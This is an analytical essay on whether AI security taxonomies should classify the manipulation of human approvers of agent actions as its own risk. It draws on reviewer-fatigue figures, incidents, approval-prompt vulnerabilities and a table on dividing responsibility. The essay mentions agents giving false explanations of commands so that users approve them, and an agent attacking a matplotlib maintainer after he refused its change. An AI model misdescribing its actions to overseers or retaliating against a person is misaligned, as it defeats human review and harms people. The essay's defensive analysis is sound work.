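The strongest argument for a separate category is that so many other protections depend on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, of which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. Some of those evaluators probably judged the quality of finished work rather than whether to allow an action, but the figure shows how much depends on human judgement. OWASP recommends a second check on AI-generated knowledge before anyone uses it in critical decisions, and acknowledges that this check faces the same problem of scale described in its entry on overwhelmed reviewers.

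Improving the model doesn't restore a reviewer's attention, and it may not save them much time either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with a third more reviewing.

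A safer model could make reviewers worse at catching the harmful requests that remain. Suppose it reduces the harmful share of requests from 1% to 0.2%. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would then miss 72% of harmful requests instead of 51%. Fewer harmful requests would get through overall, about 1.4 per thousand requests instead of 5.1, so the safer model is still well worth having. But an assessment of the model alone would not show that the reviewer had become a weaker safeguard.

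Supporters of a category can also argue that analysts who record only how the attacker got in don't count the human part of an incident. For example, an analyst could classify the Bybit theft as a compromised developer's computer without mentioning that three people approved the transaction. Incident counts can affect priorities. Lambros and Wilson report that incident data now accounts for a quarter of the weight in OWASP's ranking for language-model applications, and a survey of about 29 practitioners accounts for the rest.

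However, a new category would not by itself fix the incident counts. About 95% of the labelled incidents came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, which are unlikely to include cases where a tired reviewer approved an accurate prompt. OWASP ranked three of its candidate risks on the practitioners' votes alone because the incident data couldn't support an estimate. Reviewer manipulation might well need to be ranked the same way until incident reports routinely record what reviewers saw and decided.

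### The case against

Existing taxonomies already cover most of the subject. ATT&CK has an entry for repeated login requests, and CWE-451 covers misleading interfaces. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarizes ASI09 as the abuse of trust and "authority bias" to get unsafe approvals, which could include some pressure as well as deception. Microsoft (2026) also lists human-in-the-loop bypass in its taxonomy of agent failures, as an existing problem that agents make materially worse.

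These entries leave gaps, but a broad new category would overlap with all of them. *SoK* lists mutually exclusive categories as one aim of a taxonomy. With the new category, an analyst who had to choose one label for a fake approval screen would have to decide whether the interface or the reviewer mattered more, even though the attack needed both.

A category named after the reviewer could also encourage organisations to blame the reviewer. If an investigation concludes that "the approver was manipulated", the obvious response is more training, which seems to protect people only weakly, and the designer may keep a prompt that nobody could understand. A reviewer can supply almost none of the things that *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* lists as requirements for a meaningful review. These include a concise summary of the action, a target the reviewer can verify, warning signs,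 a way to reject or revise the request, and enough time.

This objection is serious for a category called something like "human error", but less serious for one defined around the approval gate. An entry called "approval gate fails under load" would direct readers' attention to the volume of requests and the people who control it.

### Four ways to classify the same cases

A classification could have one category for all reviewer manipulation, or separate categories for flooding, false context and social engineering. It could keep its existing categories and add a "reviewer affected" tag. Or it could treat a reviewer's failure to stop harm as a safety failure mode, whether or not anyone attacked. The table shows how each option would classify four incidents and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

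| Case | One category | Three categories | Existing category plus tag | Safety failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Yes | Flooding, perhaps also social engineering | Repeated login requests, tagged | Yes |
| Bybit | Yes | False context | Supply chain compromise or CWE-451, tagged | Yes |
| XZ Utils | Yes for Debian's adoption of the release, arguable for Tan's promotion | Social engineering, then false context | Supply chain compromise, tagged | Yes |
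| matplotlib | Only under a broad definition | Social engineering, under a broad definition | Rogue agent, tag arguable | No, the maintainer refused |
| Tester experiment | No, there was no attacker | None | No incident to tag | Yes, as a measured weakness |

XZ Utils is hard to classify because it involved several decisions. Collin made Tan a co-maintainer but never approved the backdoor, while Debian accepted a release that contained it. The matplotlib case is hard to classify because Scott Shambaugh refused the change, the agent attacked him only afterwards, and the code wasn't obviously harmful.

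Suppose one analyst applies the single category only when a reviewer approved the harmful action, and considers only Collin's decision in the XZ case. That analyst includes Uber and Bybit. A second analyst also counts failed attempts and the promotion of an attacker, and therefore adds XZ and matplotlib. They agree on three of the five cases (60%), but chance would give 44%, so kappa is only 0.29. Five hand-picked cases can't predict how often analysts would agree in practice, but they show that two details of the definition can greatly affect agreement. Both analysts know the same facts, so a written rule on attempts and delegated authority would remove the disagreement.

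The Uber case is harder to classify with three categories because the facts are uncertain. Analysts would probably agree more often if they recorded what the attacker did, such as sending repeated requests or posing as the IT department, without inferring what the contractor felt. They could also assign more than one category when an attack combined methods.

Defenders would act differently under each option. A single category would give someone a reason to test the whole approval process. InfoWorld reports that Microsoft already advises security teams to audit the experience of human reviewers as a security control. But a company might respond to a single category by cutting the number of prompts and think it had dealt with the problem, even though its reviewers still relied on one screen that an attacker could alter.

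Three separate categories would make it easier to identify a fix for each, such as number matching for logins like Uber's, a separate display for transfers like Bybit's, and a second maintainer for projects like XZ. But they would also require three assessments, and a small team might do only the easiest one.

A tag would still let engineers repair the point where the attacker got in. It would also let researchers find every incident that involved a reviewer, provided analysts filled it in. It would be more useful if it recorded whether the reviewer approved or refused, because *The Agent Incident Registry* leaves refusals out of its ASI09 records. However, a tag on past incidents gives little help to someone designing a new system who wants to know what could go wrong.

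Classifying reviewer manipulation as a safety failure mode would lead an organisation to measure how often its reviewers miss harmful requests, without waiting for an attack. Of the four options, only this one clearly covers the tester experiment. But ordinary miss rates can badly understate the danger from an attacker who can choose which request goes unchecked.

An organisation can use different options for different purposes. A threat list would probably work best with three entries under a common heading, so that someone is responsible for the approval gate and each route still gets its own remedy. For an incident database, the tag is more useful than a new category, and an organisation that evaluates reviewers needs the safety failure mode. A single undivided category is the weakest option, because the routes it groups together have little in common except their target.

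### When an approval prompt misleads

Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve a command, the approval prompt describes it misleadingly, and the programmer approves. Whoever reports the problem may want the vendor to treat it as a vulnerability, with a fix and an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The vendor may reply that the programmer agreed to the command.

Vendors' documentation gives users much of the responsibility. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the boundary around the project folder is only a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Users who want the operating system to enforce a limit must turn on sandboxing. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation also made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. Microsoft's *Secure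 development with AI in VS Code* tells users to check an agent's actual tool inputs, "not only the agent's explanation".

Anthropic and Microsoft have treated some failures around approval as product faults. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* describes a bug, since fixed by Anthropic, that let code in a project run before the user had accepted Claude Code's startup trust dialog. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes an agent that could write outside the folder the user had opened if the user had turned on automatic approval of edits. In both cases, the harmful step could happen without anyone approving it. These cases are consistent with a distinction between software that skips the approval step and a person who makes the wrong decision at that step, though two cases don't establish a policy.

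There are good reasons for that distinction. Engineers can repair software that runs code too early, but they can't write an approval prompt that predicts every effect of a command. Language models will also sometimes describe their own work wrongly. If every misleading explanation counted as a vulnerability, vendors would keep receiving reports of problems they couldn't completely fix. Users also know things the vendor doesn't, such as whether a folder contains the only copy of their work.

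But users can take responsibility for a review only if the product makes one possible. Anthropic itself wrote in August that permission prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Its own testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Making users responsible may settle who was at fault afterwards, but it does little to stop the command. Anthropic also lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among Claude Code's own safeguards, so it accepts that the number of prompts is partly a matter for the product. (The mitigation is support for allow rules.)

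A fairer way to divide responsibility would be to ask whether a careful user could have found out the truth in a reasonable time.

| What was wrong | Could a careful user have known? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt showed a different command from the one that ran | No | Product vulnerability |
| The prompt showed the exact command but not its hidden effects | Only by reading the code it would run | Design weakness, which previews and sandboxing can reduce |
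| The command was accurate but the agent's explanation was false | Often, by reading the command | Shared, with the vendor keeping the explanation visibly separate |
| Every prompt was accurate, but there were hundreds a day | For any one prompt, but not for all of them | Safety failure mode |

Analysts could still disagree about hidden effects. A security expert might think that anyone should look inside a script before running it, while the programmer sees a test command that has been harmless many times before. This disagreement matters less in a sandbox, where a mistaken approval can do less damage. Microsoft notes that approving a command in VS Code doesn't expand its access to files and networks beyond the sandbox.

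The vendor's decision also affects what later researchers can count. If vendors issue CVE entries only when software skips the gate, incidents in which a prompt misled the reviewer will rarely appear in the databases that Lambros and Wilson used. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that such incidents are rare.
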